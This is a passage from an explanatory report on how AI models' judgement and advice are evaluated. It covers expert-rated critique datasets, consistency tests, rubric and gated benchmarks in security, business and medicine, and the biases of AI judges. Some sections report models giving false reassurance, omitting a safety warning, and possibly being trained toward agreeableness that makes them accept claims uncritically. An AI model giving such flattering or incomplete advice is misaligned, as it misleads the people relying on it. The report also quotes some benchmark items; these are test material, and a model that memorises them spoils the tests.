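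The evidence for this claim is mostly informal. Philosophers have settled few of their large debates, but both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks mainly teach those arguments. Cooper and colleagues also assume that grading arguments helps people reach better conclusions, since people usually decide such questions by weighing arguments. This assumption is less secure, because an adviser could grade every objection to the lower offer correctly and still give the minor ones too much weight when making a recommendation.

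### Position texts, critiques and ratings

Each item in the Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA) dataset consists of a position text, a critique that tries to refute it, and experts' ratings of the critique. A position text can be a single line or an essay of many pages, and may be about ethics, politics, the philosophy of mind, AI safety or decision theory (the study of how to choose rationally). The researchers took most of the texts from books, magazines, blogs and online forums.

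Language models wrote about half of the critiques in the paper. The researchers had models produce a large number, then picked many of those on which their best AI judges disagreed, which made the dataset harder for models. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that the dataset has since grown and the main score has changed.

| | 2025 paper | August 2026 version |
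|---|---|---|
| Critiques | 951 | 1,461 |
| Position texts | 442 | 560 |
| Expert ratings | 1,458 | 2,140 |
| Main score for models | Ranking error (lower is better) | Correlation with experts × 100 (higher is better) |

The experts rate each critique from 0 to 1 on seven dimensions:

- Centrality: how badly the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false.
- Strength: how far the critique refutes those claims.
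- Correctness: how much of what the critique asserts is true.
- Clarity: how precisely a reader who makes some effort can pin down its meaning.
- Dead weight: how much of the text neither makes an argument nor clarifies one.
- Single issue: whether the critique keeps to one point.
- Overall: how good the critique is, all things considered.

Suppose an AI system advises the owner to take the higher offer because it brings in $100,000 more and her staff will easily find other work. One critique is that legal fees would reduce the difference to $95,000. This is true, so its strength is 1, but its centrality might be only 0.05 because the advice would still hold. Another critique is that no other local employer needs people who can assemble electronics. If half the case for the advice depends on the claim that staff will easily find other work, this critique's centrality is 0.5. If it makes that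 claim 60% less believable, its strength is 0.6. The product is 0.3, so someone who had fully accepted the advice should now be 30% less confident in it. To reach the overall rating, the rater starts from this product and adjusts it for insight, clarity and errors.

Several of the rating rules help keep critiques from scoring well just by sounding good. Appeals to authority don't raise a critique's strength rating. A complaint that a position ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue counts as dead weight unless the critic names those complexities. A critique can also be entirely correct but worthless if all its points are trivial.

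Emery Cooper rated 946 of the 951 critiques in the paper, and five other people rated smaller numbers. Reading a short text and rating its critique usually took 5 to 15 minutes. Apart from some early ratings, the raters could not see where a critique came from, and they gave their first ratings without seeing one another's. When two ratings differed widely, the raters discussed why. A rater who had overlooked something could then add a new rating, and the dataset kept the old one as well.

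### A critique that Claude Opus 4 overrated

One of the position texts contains an argument meant to bridge the gap between "is" and "ought". Many philosophers hold that no set of purely descriptive statements can prove that anyone ought to do anything. The premises of the proposed counterexample are that Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. The conclusion is that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

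One critique in the dataset is that the argument is logically valid but doesn't bridge the is-ought gap: "After all, Premise 1 already contains an 'ought'." Three experts rated the critique 0, 0 and 0.05 overall, while Claude Opus 4, a leading model of mid-2025, rated it 0.9.

The critique objects to the wrong premise. The first premise is only about what Aunt Dahlia believes, so someone who thinks that nobody has moral obligations could accept it. The second premise, that all of her beliefs are true, is a moral claim because it implies that whenever she believes a person ought to do something, that person ought to do it. Another critique in the dataset makes this point, and the same experts rated it between 0.95 and 1.

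Opus 4 noticed that the first premise describes a belief, but still concluded that it contained a hidden moral claim, and called this a well-known fallacy. The model may have accepted the weak critique because it resembles a sound and familiar objection. The experts also gave the critique full marks for centrality and clarity, so a grader who looked only for a clear attack on the main point would have been misled too. The mistake was one of the model's largest on the dataset, but Cooper and colleagues describe it as a fairly typical kind of mistake, because the model reached a wrong conclusion after little reasoning.

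### Scoring a model's ranking

To test a model, the researchers ask it to rate the critiques and compare its ratings with Cooper's. The paper's main measure, the weighted pairwise ranking error, uses every pair of critiques of the same position. The penalty for a pair is zero if the model puts the two critiques in the same order as Cooper, the difference between Cooper's two ratings if it reverses them, and half that difference if it rates them the same. The error for a position is the average penalty over its pairs, and the final score is the average error over all positions.

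Suppose an expert gives three critiques 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1. There are three pairs, with differences of 0.4, 0.8 and 0.4. A model that swaps the first two critiques gets one pair wrong and has an error of

0.4 / 3 ≈ 0.13.

A model that reverses the whole order has an error of 1.6 / 3, or about 0.53. A model that guesses at random gets each pair wrong half the time, so its average error is half of that, about 0.27. If the expert had given two critiques 0.45 and 0.43, the penalty for ranking them in the wrong order would have been only 0.02, which is sensible because the expert may not have had a firm preference.

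In the paper, random ratings had an error of 0.173, which means the expert's ratings of two critiques of the same position differed by about 0.35 on average. GPT-5 had the lowest error at 0.080, then OpenAI's o3-pro at 0.083 and Claude Opus 4.1 at 0.090, but the margins of error were too wide to separate the three. GPT-4o had an error of 0.146, and GPT-4.1 nano did no better than random. Newer models do better. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, an August 2026 post that mainly describes a model trained on the LMCA ratings, gives Claude Opus 4.8 an error of 0.050 in a small evaluation.

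Scoring a model on how it ranks critiques can hide serious misjudgements. A model that rated every critique between 0.8 and 0.9 would have no error if the order were right, even if most of the critiques were poor. Cooper and colleagues chose a ranking because measures of absolute accuracy reward a model for matching the experts' usual harshness. The average overall rating was a little above 0.3, and under squared error only a few leading models did better than a constant guess of that average. The correlation in the 2026 version is also unaffected by whether a model is generally too harsh or too generous, so neither score shows the owner whether a critique rated 0.9 deserves that rating.

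### Testing whether answers fit together

A grader can also look for contradictions between a model's answers, without relying on an expert's opinion of any particular answer. Suppose the owner asks one copy of a model how likely a large rival is to release a radar light next year, and gets 30%. She asks another copy how likely the rival is to release one next year and also undercut her price, and gets 40%. The two answers can't both be right, because the rival can't be more likely to do both things than to do the first.

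Anyone betting with the model could exploit the mistake. One ticket pays $100 if the release and the lower price both happen, so the model should be willing to buy it for $40. Another pays $100 if the release happens, with or without the lower price, so the model should be willing to sell it for $30. After both trades, the model has spent $10 more than it has received.

| What happens | Paid for the tickets, net | Ticket on A and B | Ticket on A | Model's result |
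|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | −$10 | +$100 | −$100 | −$10 |
| A without B | −$10 | $0 | −$100 | −$110 |
| Not A | −$10 | $0 | $0 | −$10 |

A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites research that found language models can be exploited in this way. It also cites a study in which models often violated standard rules for consistent preferences, but did so less often when they put more effort into reasoning.

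*LLMs choose the safer gamble yet price the riskier one* reports that four models from 2026, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, were inconsistent even at their highest reasoning settings. They often chose a gamble with a modest but likely prize over one with a large but unlikely prize, yet put a higher price on the second. Suppose a model values the safer gamble at $25 and the riskier one at $30. A trader could sell it the riskier gamble for $30, let it swap that for the safer one, which it prefers, and then buy the safer one back for $25. The model would have lost $5 and would hold neither gamble. Psychologists found the same inconsistency in people in the 1970s.

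Cooper and colleagues built a consistency test for conceptual questions, called ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains). Models give probabilities or rank options by preference, and the test checks whether their answers satisfy a logical constraint, such as the rule that "A and B" can't be more likely than A. Models generated nearly 14,000 constraints of 18 types. The researchers checked and approved 567 by hand, and the published index uses only those.

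Consistency is necessary for good judgement because at least one of two contradictory answers must be wrong. In the example, the best estimate for "A and B" can't be higher than the best estimate for A, so the model's two errors must add up to at least 10 percentage points. This holds even if nobody ever learns the best estimates.

But consistency is not enough to show good judgement. If the model had said 90% for A and 80% for "A and B", it would have passed the test even if the rival had just left the bicycle business. A model that answered 50% to both questions would also pass.

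In *A preliminary experiment regarding consistency as a measure*, Oesterheld tested how closely consistency tracks skill. He measured how much each model's ratings changed across 398 reworded versions of LMCA critiques. He compared these changes with how much the model's ratings varied across the whole dataset, so that a model couldn't appear consistent by giving everything the same rating. Across 32 models, inconsistency had a correlation of 0.38 with ranking error, or 0.19 if he included one extremely inconsistent model. Even at the higher figure, consistency accounts for only about 14% of the variation in error. GPT-4.1 nano, which ranked critiques no better than chance, was among the most consistent models.

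A program can check many of the consistency constraints automatically, so Oesterheld hopes that developers could eventually make models better at philosophy by training them to be consistent. As a rough trial, he compared 116 combinations of instructions and settings for one model, GPT-5 nano. Those that made the model more consistent also tended to make it a better judge, but the correlation was only 0.24. In a similar trial with an older model, Claude Haiku 3, the correlation was close to zero.

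### The Conceptual Reasoning Index

The group's third test, DTBench, has 407 multiple-choice questions about decisions in which someone has accurately predicted what the model will do, or in which the model interacts with near-copies of itself. The best-known problem of the first kind is Newcomb's problem. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in a closed box if it expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to also take an open box containing $1,000. Philosophers disagree about what the player should do, but a question about what a particular theory recommends can have a definite answer. Oesterheld wrote most of the DTBench questions, and Cooper checked them all. The researchers leave another 130 questions, about models' attitudes to such problems, out of the index.

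The Conceptual Reasoning Index combines the three tests, with weights of 60% for LMCA and 20% each for ACCoRD and DTBench. A score of 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to the highest possible score on all three. The realistic ceiling is lower because experts' ratings are noisy. From the agreement between experts, Cooper and colleagues estimate that even an ideal judge would score only about 85 on LMCA. The ceiling for the whole index is therefore

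0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6 (95% confidence interval ±2.1). Scores had risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. DTBench accounts for little of the remaining gap, since Claude Fable 5 already answered 98% of its questions correctly. A model with all 20 DTBench points and a total of 73.6 would have earned 53.6 of the 71 points realistically available from the other two tests. Cooper and colleagues loosely expect leading models to start reaching the LMCA ceiling in about a year.

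The index covers judging arguments but not producing them, although an adviser has to do both. To test the second skill, the researchers have one model write a new critique of a position and another rate it after seeing the rubric and the experts' ratings of existing critiques of the same position. They report that these ratings are fairly accurate and hope to add the method to the index. The index's weights, like those in the composite score for Back Bay Battery, are the researchers' own choice, and they say they may change them.

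### How much the experts' ratings can support

LMCA makes up most of the index, and most of its answer key comes from one person, Cooper, who rated all but 16 of the 1,461 critiques in the 2026 version. There are only 2,140 ratings in total, so more than half of the critiques have a single rating. A model that tended to judge critiques as Cooper does would score higher than an equally good one that didn't.

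Cooper and colleagues reply by comparing her ratings with those of other experts who rated some of the same critiques. They use a second measure, a weighted average of the differences between two sets of ratings across the dimensions. On the 209 critiques in the paper that both Cooper and Oesterheld rated, Oesterheld's ratings differed from Cooper's first ratings by an average of 0.139, compared with 0.208 for GPT-5's. Two more experts, who rated 103 and 127 critiques, also came closer to Cooper's ratings than GPT-5 did. The ratings therefore reflect more than one person's taste, but the gap between experts and the best model was already modest in 2025.

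The researchers also chose 52 critiques at random. Four experts rated all of them, two rated some, and the group then met for seven to eight hours to discuss their disagreements. Before the meetings, the experts' ratings differed from the group's eventual average by between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, they differed by between 0.058 and 0.069, compared with 0.169 for GPT-5. People who talk for that long may converge for social reasons, although raters were instructed to change a rating only because of something in the argument itself. The earlier figures are therefore better evidence of independent agreement, but they slightly understate the experts' disagreement because the average includes each expert's own final ratings.

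The agreement is also less impressive because four of the six raters wrote the paper, and people who work together on the same problems may share assumptions that other philosophers would reject. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that different raters might have produced different results. They found that most stubborn disagreements came from reading a text differently, and far fewer from disagreeing about the conclusion. In one case, raters who held opposite views of a critique's conclusion still largely agreed about the critique's strength. This supports the central claim, but they report no comparable measure of how much the same raters disagreed about conclusions in general.

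Sometimes an argument can't be graded separately from its conclusion. The position in one text is that poverty does not reduce a person's freedom, because only interference by others can do that. A critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and suggests that both are equally unfree to walk. Cooper gave the critique 0.35 overall, while three other experts gave it between 0.70 and 0.78. Discussion did not resolve the difference, because the scores depended on how convincing each rater found the comparison. The owner's question about her staff could easily split raters in the same way.

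Style is another possible source of error. Cooper and colleagues admit that the model-written critiques in the dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones they wrote themselves are almost always strong, so a model could do well by recognising who wrote a critique. The raters weren't shown the source, but they could often recognise a model's writing too, and this might have lowered their ratings. The same seems to have happened with the physicians who knew that a model had written the medical answers.

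Later evidence suggests that style can also mislead models in the other direction, making them overrate weak critiques. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examined critiques that the experts had rated 0.1 or lower. Before any training on the ratings, the open model Qwen 3.6-27B gave scores of at least 0.9 to 29% of the model-written critiques and 10% of those written by people. Part of this difference may arise because the researchers had looked for critiques that were difficult for AI judges. Training on the experts' ratings removed these errors, and the improvement persisted when the researchers reworded the critiques. The model therefore had not simply memorised phrases, but it may still have relied on features that rewording leaves intact.

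Outsiders can't easily investigate these problems, because the dataset is not public, according to the description of LMCA by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Researchers have to request access, which helps keep the ratings out of models' training data but limits how many people can check them. The project's independence is another consideration, since the group at Redwood Research built the index in collaboration with Anthropic, whose model ranks first.

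LMCA scores closely follow models' general capability, as Oesterheld acknowledges, so a high score may partly reflect better general reading and logic. Cooper and colleagues' rankings showed no sign that newer models were worse judges of arguments, which they had worried might result from training models to please users. They also found that the extended reasoning that helps models with mathematics and coding made little difference. It lowered Claude Opus 4.1's error from 0.090 to 0.086 but raised Claude Sonnet 4's from 0.098 to 0.112. Their best guess is that models learn this kind of reasoning on problems with checkable answers and that it doesn't carry over well. Still, the index sometimes ranks models differently from other tests. Claude Fable 5 was Anthropic's best model on many outside benchmarks in August 2026, but Opus 5 scored higher on the index.

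## How do experts grade advice?

The experts who rated critiques for the Conceptual Reasoning Index judged one short argument at a time. Practical advice is harder to mark because an answer can get one point right, get another wrong and omit a third. Researchers therefore usually mark each criterion in a rubric separately.

### Building a rubric

In *HelpBench*, Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues (2026) followed the usual steps to test advice about digital privacy, safety and security. They chose 50 Reddit posts on each of nine topics, such as scams, hacked accounts and harassment, and reworded them to sound like questions to a chatbot. Researchers with more than ten years' experience in the field then wrote a rubric for each of the 450 questions. One drafted it, sometimes starting from a model's draft, and another checked it.

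The experts made each criterion worth one, two, three or five points. An answer earns points for including what it should say and for avoiding what it shouldn't, such as a common misconception. Every rubric ends with the same criteria for delivery, such as tone, excess detail and whether the most important information comes first. The score is the points earned divided by the maximum.

Eighteen models answered every question five times. That produced 40,500 answers, so the researchers used an AI judge to mark them and checked its marks against their own on one answer per question. The correlation between the two sets of marks was 0.96 for the factual criteria and 0.78 for delivery.

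The models' average score was 82%, and GPT 5.0 did best with 87%. Newer versions mostly scored within a few points of older ones. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that 14% of answers, or about one in seven, scored below 65%, although they describe this as about one in ten.

### A wrong answer that scored 56%

One person in HelpBench destroys sensitive files by moving them into an encrypted folder, called a vault, and then shredding the vault. The person asks whether every step is necessary. This method is flawed because moving a file into the vault leaves the original on the disk, where recovery software may find it. One model called the method thorough and never mentioned the flaw, but its answer still earned 24 of 43 points (55.8%).

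| Part of the rubric | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Facts to include | 22 | 8 |
| Factual errors to avoid | 8 | 3 |
| Delivery | 13 | 13 |
| Total | 43 | 24 |

The answer received only 37% of the points for facts but all the points for delivery. Three of the delivery points were for putting the most important information first, even though the answer began with the false reassurance.

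An average of 82% doesn't mean that the models supplied 82% of what the experts wanted, because answers also earn points for avoiding mistakes. A reply of "I don't know" would avoid every listed mistake and so earn 18 of the 43 points, or 42%. An answer that also earned 10 of the 25 points for things it should do would score 65%.

### When one omission outweighs everything else

Another HelpBench question was about removing spyware from a device in a case of domestic abuse. Most models gave technical instructions without warning that sudden removal can alert the abuser and lead to physical violence. Suppose the rubric had 40 points, with 5 for this warning. An answer that missed only the warning would score 87.5%, slightly above the best model's average. But the correct instructions don't make up for the missing warning, because following them creates the danger.

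Giving the warning more points would only partly help, since enough smaller points can still outweigh it. A mandatory criterion solves this, because an answer that fails it gets no credit.

*KWBench* (Maloo, 2026) is a benchmark of 223 professional tasks built around this rule. The model receives the memos, figures and emails that a practitioner would have, and a request for a document or a decision, but nobody tells it what kind of problem it faces. In one task, an employer has offered a job candidate $180,000 and can go no higher than $195,000. She says another firm has offered her $210,000. The file contains signs that she may be bluffing. For example, $210,000 is above the market range for the job, and in interviews she asked about working hours, not pay. A model that immediately offers $195,000 has accepted her claim without question and revealed the employer's limit.

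Each rubric has five mandatory criteria, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. If an answer fails any mandatory criterion, its score is 0. Otherwise, the score is

0.40 + 0.35g + 0.25i,

where g and i are the shares of good-to-have and ideal criteria that it meets.

This gate can give a very different score from ordinary averaging. Suppose one of the companies that want to buy the lighting firm gives the owner 48 hours to accept. An AI system values the firm correctly, works out the tax and explains the contract, and its reply meets nine of ten equally weighted criteria. But it doesn't ask why the buyer is in a hurry, which the tenth criterion requires because the buyer may fear a better offer from someone else. That criterion is mandatory, so the gate gives the reply 0, while averaging gives it 90%. An owner who relied on the reply could accept too low a price.

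The best model in Maloo's test, Claude Opus 4.6, passed the gate on 27.9% of tasks. Answers that passed usually scored around 80%, whichever leading model wrote them. Even on tasks where Opus 4.6 scored zero, it met about 60% of the good-to-have criteria. Much of its failed work was therefore competent in other respects and would have earned substantial credit without the gate.

A model can meet most of the mandatory criteria and still have a low pass rate, because an answer must meet all five to pass. If a model met each criterion 77.5% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all five only 0.775⁵, or 28%, of the time. Marking errors compound in the same way. An AI judge that wrongly failed one criterion in twenty would reject about 23% of perfect answers.

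Maloo says that models can explain the relevant concept when asked about it directly, but fail to apply it when nothing in the request points to it. For example, a model might correctly explain that a claim is weak evidence if it takes no effort to make, but then accept such a claim from a job candidate. One suggested cause is that training rewards models for being agreeable and completing the task as given, which discourages them from suspecting the other side's motives.

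However, no experiment in the paper tests this explanation. Maloo proposes repeating the tasks with an explicit hint. If scores rose sharply, the models' main difficulty would be noticing the problem, but if scores stayed low, the models might be unable to solve it even after noticing it. The benchmark also has no human scores, so nobody knows how many experienced managers would pass the 107 tasks that every model failed.

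### HealthBench and its successors

Medicine has some of the largest rubric benchmarks. OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 with 5,000 realistic health conversations. According to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*, 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped build it, and its rubrics contain 48,562 different criteria. *InclusionMed* (2026), an evaluation that combines several medical benchmarks, tested eight models on HealthBench and left it out because it no longer separates current models well.

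HealthBench Professional, OpenAI's successor to HealthBench, covers questions that clinicians ask in their own work. *MDIA* (2026) reports that OpenAI selected the benchmark's 525 cases from 15,079 conversations. In about a third of the cases, doctors had been looking for weaknesses in the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that, at launch, GPT-5.4 scored 59.0 in ChatGPT for Clinicians and 48.1 without it. Doctors with web access and unlimited time scored 43.7.

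OpenAI built the test and ran it on its own models, so it had an interest in the result. Doctors also don't usually write chat-style replies, which OpenAI acknowledged as a limitation when it compared models with physicians on the original HealthBench. A physician's short note to a colleague might be good advice and still miss many of the test's criteria.

Before launch, doctors also tried the same product in 6,924 conversations from their everyday work and, according to OpenAI, rated 99.6% of its responses safe and accurate. This figure is very different from the benchmark result, partly because the benchmark deliberately favours hard cases. "Safe and accurate" is also a lower standard than containing everything a panel of physicians would want, so a clinician can't judge how good the advice is from either figure alone.

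*InclusionMed* ran HealthBench Professional on later models and broke the scores down by the kind of expertise each task required. The last row gives the median score for the ten models that ranked highest across all the paper's benchmarks.

| HealthBench Professional score (0–100) | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
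| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of ten models | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models scored higher on communicating with patients than on making clinical decisions. A hospital that chose a model by its overall score could miss a serious weakness, such as DeepSeek's 21.0 on safety and ethics.

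HealthBench Professional tests a model's next reply to a clinician's question. *KlinikeBench* (2026) tests more of a consultation. Clinicians wrote its 333 tasks, in which the model has to question a simulated patient and decide which examinations to order. The best models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, succeeded on fewer than 30% of tasks, although diagnostic accuracy reached 90.7%. Some models diagnosed well from a complete chart but did much worse when they had to get the information by talking to the patient. Similarly, a business adviser may be able to give good advice from a full set of accounts but fail to ask the owner for them.

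### Comparing whole pieces of work

Experts can also judge an answer without a rubric, by comparing it with another professional's work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, used this method. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations, from finance to nursing. A typical task takes an expert seven hours and produces a document such as a report, a spreadsheet or a set of slides. For 220 of the tasks, other experts in the same occupation ranked the models' work against a professional's without being told which was which. Each comparison took over an hour on average.

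In the October 2025 paper, experts rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons. Much stronger models have appeared since, so this figure doesn't show what current systems can do.

Experts comparing two documents can weigh everything together, including points that a rubric might leave out, but appearance can also affect their choice. Claude did especially well on formatting and layout, while GPT-5 was stronger on accuracy. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its work carefully, including how its pages looked, experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. Some experts may also have recognised the models by their style. Two experts agreed on 71% of comparisons, so a single expert's preference is weak evidence about any one document.

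GDPval's instructions are detailed and complete, the opposite of KWBench's, so a model could do well on GDPval by carrying out instructions that someone else had thought through. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse when they received less context.

APEX, a similar benchmark, uses rubrics. Its tasks take experts one to eight hours. A model's score is the percentage of criteria it meets, without a gate. Its creators acknowledge, in a remark that Maloo quotes, that "a response that scores 60% might be effectively useless".

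### What a rubric's authors bring to it

The people who write a rubric also decide what good advice is. HelpBench criticises models for suggesting that someone who had lost an account write to a named executive, because this would not work if everyone did it. But it might work for the person who asked. HelpBench also criticises a model for leaving it to the user to decide whether to get around a platform's ban. Seven of HelpBench's eight authors work at Google, which runs platforms that ban users. Help Net Security's *LLM security advice looks solid until you check the hard cases* calls such standards defensible but notes that they express a particular view of what safety advice should do.

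With a gate, a disputed opinion can decide the whole score. In one KWBench task, a company with enough money for six months can either cut everyone's pay by 40% or lay some people off. Both options save the same amount, and 42 of its 50 employees have signed a petition for the pay cut. An answer must choose layoffs to get any credit. Maloo argues that the best employees would leave after a pay cut because they could easily find other jobs. This is a serious argument, but an adviser who chose the pay cut and had a plan for keeping those employees would still score zero. The lighting firm's owner, who is wondering what she owes her staff, might prefer that adviser.

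Weighting the criteria raises a similar problem. *GAPS* (2025) objects that HealthBench gives no clear reason for ranking one criterion above another, and proposes deriving criteria from published medical guidelines. That would make the choices easier to trace, but such guidelines rarely exist for business and personal decisions.

When graders mark each criterion separately, an answer can also earn credit for mentioning the right point without acting on it. For example, a reply to the owner could mention, as the eleventh of twelve considerations, that the buyer's hurry may mean a better offer is coming, and still recommend signing today.

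Maloo's rules for writing criteria favour checking what an answer proposes over what it acknowledges. HelpBench deducts points for unnecessary detail, and HealthBench Professional adjusts its scores for length. These measures discourage padding, but an answer can still be short, well organised and wrong about what matters most, as the reply about the vault was.

### When experts disagree

Even with a rubric, experts often mark the same answer differently. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians, each on whether an answer met a specific criterion. Usually two physicians judged each case, and they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement could be due to chance, because the physicians marked 77% of criteria as met, and two people who did so at random would disagree only about 35% of the time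 (2 × 0.77 × 0.23).

Most of the variation in the physicians' marks depended on the particular case. Differences between physicians, such as how strictly they marked, accounted for only 2.4%, and differences between criteria for another 15.8%. Physicians agreed about clearly good and clearly bad answers but often split on those in between, where an owner or a patient would most want an expert's opinion.

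The odds of disagreement were about two and a half times as high when the patient's question was ambiguous or left out important facts. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Clearer questions might therefore reduce disagreement, although missing information explained only about 3% of the variation. Clearer questions would also make the test less realistic, because people often leave out important facts when they ask for help.

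On some questions, experts have no agreed answer to put in a rubric. The *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions Benchmark* therefore records what models tend to recommend and doesn't mark them right or wrong. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, developed it with the company Scale AI. It has 400 multiple-choice scenarios, 100 each on escalating a dispute, intervening abroad, cooperating with other states and forming alliances. The scenarios are written about "Actor A" and "Actor B", and the researchers then substitute real countries, which gave them 66,473 responses in all.

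In scenarios with a choice between using force and avoiding it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose force about 17% of the time and a Llama 3.1 model about 45%. Both were more likely to recommend escalation when advising France and the United Kingdom than when advising the other countries in the comparison. These models date from 2024, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems, but they show that this kind of test can reveal large differences between models. A government that switched from the Claude model to the Llama model could receive much more aggressive advice without asking for it.

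The test can't show which model gives better advice, since the right amount of force depends on the scenario. CSIS concludes that using off-the-shelf models in national security decisions remains high-risk. The difference between the two models supports that warning, because the choice of model would partly determine the policy. The risk would remain even if models agreed closely, because they could all favor too much or too little force.

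## Can AI models grade each other's judgement?

Experts are too slow and expensive to mark every answer in a large evaluation, whereas one AI judge that Soumik tested in *Judging the Judges* (2026) cost about a tenth of a cent per comparison. Most large evaluations therefore use AI judges, so their results are reliable only if those judges mark accurately.

### Prompting a judge and checking its marks

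An AI judge is usually an ordinary language model that receives a question, one or more answers and instructions for marking them. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight models answer 620 questions from practising physicians, then had each model grade all eight answers to every question. The researchers told each judge to act as an expert American physician, score each answer from 0 to 5 for accuracy, clinical usefulness, quality of sources, ease of checking and completeness, and then rank the answers from best to worst. They hid the models' names and shuffled the answers.

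Other prompts show the judge two answers and ask for "A", "B" or "tie". Researchers can add a rubric, ask the judge to reason step by step, or ask twice, swapping the order of the answers the second time. Soumik found that doing all three raised Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with people's verdicts by 11.5 percentage points, to 69.5%. The comparisons came from MT-Bench, a widely used set of chatbot answers that people have already compared.

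A percentage like this is hard to interpret because two graders will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for that:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Suppose an expert and an AI judge agree on 80% of answers, and each calls 70% of them good. By chance alone, both would say "good" 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7) and both would say "bad" 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so chance agreement is 58%. Kappa divides the agreement above chance (0.80 − 0.58 = 0.22) by the maximum possible above chance (1 − 0.58 = 0.42), which gives about 0.52. A kappa of 0 means no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If each had called 90% of the answers good, the same 80% agreement would mean they never agreed that an answer was bad. Chance agreement would then be 82%, and kappa would be about −0.11.

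An AI judge's agreement with experts can be compared with the experts' agreement with each other. For the physicians who marked HealthBench answers, kappa works out at roughly 0.36. An AI judge that agrees with physicians at a similar kappa might be as good as another physician, or it might make different and worse mistakes.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 AI judges, including leading models from early 2026. On MT-Bench, the judges matched people's verdicts 79% to 85% of the time, but their kappas, which correct for chance agreement, were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement can't fully explain this gap, as the paper suggests it does. If verdicts of A, B and tie were equally common, chance agreement would be one third, and 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78. The percentages also leave out every comparison that people called a tie, while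 the kappas apparently include them.

A judge's score also depends on the test. MT-Bench records which answer people preferred, whereas JudgeBench records which answer is correct. On JudgeBench, the same judges' kappas ranged from 0.27 to 0.88, and Llama 3.3 70B fell from fifth place to second from last. A judge that predicts people's preferences fairly well may therefore be poor at recognising correct answers, which is a serious weakness in a grader of advice.

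### What judges reward besides quality

Some judges favour an answer because of its position. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) gave judges from four older families of open models the same pairs of answers in both orders. The judges picked a different winner in 55.4% of cases when the order changed. Random choices would have produced only 50%, so the judges were systematically following the order.

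Newer judges are often less biased by the order of the answers, but they vary. Norman and colleagues measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%, and found a gap of 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Qwen also gave almost the same verdicts when the researchers repeated the test, so a judge can be consistent and still be biased. The usual remedy is to show the judge each pair in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict. This doubles the number of judgements and discards any real preference the judge had in those cases.

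The evidence on whether judges favour longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between an answer's length and the verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used a single prompt and ordinary answers. Soumik tested padding directly by pairing answers with versions that were about 2.8 times as long but no better, and tested formatting by pairing plain answers with versions that had the same content but used formatting such as headings and lists. In the table, 0 means no bias, and a positive score means the judge preferred the longer or formatted version more often than the other.

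| Judge | Preference for the longer version | Preference for the formatted version |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Four of the five judges chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose it only 57% of the time on average. Some preference for formatting could be reasonable, because it can make an answer easier to read. The five judges all date from 2024 and 2025. Among the 2026 models that Ansari and colleagues tested, an answer twice as long typically ranked 1.31 places higher out of eight, but longer medical answers may also have been more complete.

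Models also grade confident writing more favourably. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite 504 research papers to sound either more or less confident without changing the science. Six other models then reviewed the papers and consistently favoured the confident versions. This may reflect a penalty for caution more than a reward for confidence, because the cautious versions differed far more from the originals. The originals had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions and 13.6 in the cautious ones.

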